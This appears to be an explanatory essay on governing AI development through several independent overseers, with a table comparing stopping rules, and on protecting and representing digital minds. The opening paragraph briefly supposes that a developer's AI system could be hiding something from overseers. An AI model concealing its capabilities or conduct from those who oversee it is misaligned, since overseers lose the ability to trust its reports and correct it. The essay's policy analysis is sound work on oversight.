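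A country can have few AI developers but many organisations able to stop them. If it had two developers, for example, auditors, courts, legislators from every major party and allied governments could watch both. Forethought recommends giving several of these groups information about what the AI can do, how the developer uses it and what instructions it follows. The groups would also need powerful AI of their own, or they might be unable to tell whether the developer's system was hiding something.

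How well this works depends on how many overseers have to object before a project stops. Suppose the overseers judge independently, and each objects to 80 percent of dangerous projects and 5 percent of safe ones.

| Rule for stopping a project | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of five objects | 99.97% | 23% |
| At least three of five object | 94% | 0.1% |
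| All five object | 33% | Almost none |

Requiring objections from three of five overseers is much better on both counts than relying on one overseer, and it doesn't add a developer to the race. The advantage disappears if all five rely on the same misleading report from the developer. The overseers also need legal power that the developer or the president can't simply take away.

Several developers could also operate under one safety rule, set by law to avoid the antitrust problems of a private agreement. They could check one another's systems and sell to different parts of the government, and the rule would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety. But a lone regulator would be a single point of failure, so this arrangement also needs several overseers.

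### Who speaks for digital minds

A group of overseers could still include no one who is interested in protecting digital minds. If one person in 100 would make this a priority, the chance that a group of five randomly chosen decision-makers includes at least one such person is about 5 percent. For a group of 500, it is over 99 percent. One advocate might be enough if the others don't object strongly and are willing to trade, but not if protection would be very expensive for them.

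If there were only a few producers, they could adopt protections for digital minds quickly, but they could also all neglect them, since neglect would save each of them money. With more producers, policies are more likely to vary. Anthropic, for example, has banned cruelty, while Microsoft opposes such measures. A single project led by someone who shared Microsoft's view would have adopted no such protections. Differences between companies also let researchers compare approaches.

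Companies could avoid their duties without openly refusing them. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* gives the example of a hypothetical law against arbitrarily deleting AI systems with a particular internal design, which the law treats as a sign of a digital mind. Companies could change that design while keeping the system's abilities, and the design might then stop being a reliable sign. They could also fund research that favours whichever test suits them. The post estimates that fewer than ten full-time researchers are paying close attention to the governance of digital minds, so a few companies could hire nearly all of them.

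If digital minds could vote, a country could take control of an international project by creating digital citizens faster than the others. Forethought recommends fixing each country's voting power to prevent this. But a billion new digital citizens would then add nothing to their country's influence, however badly the project treated them. If the rules were temporary, the members would at least have to consider by a set date whether digital minds should have a say.
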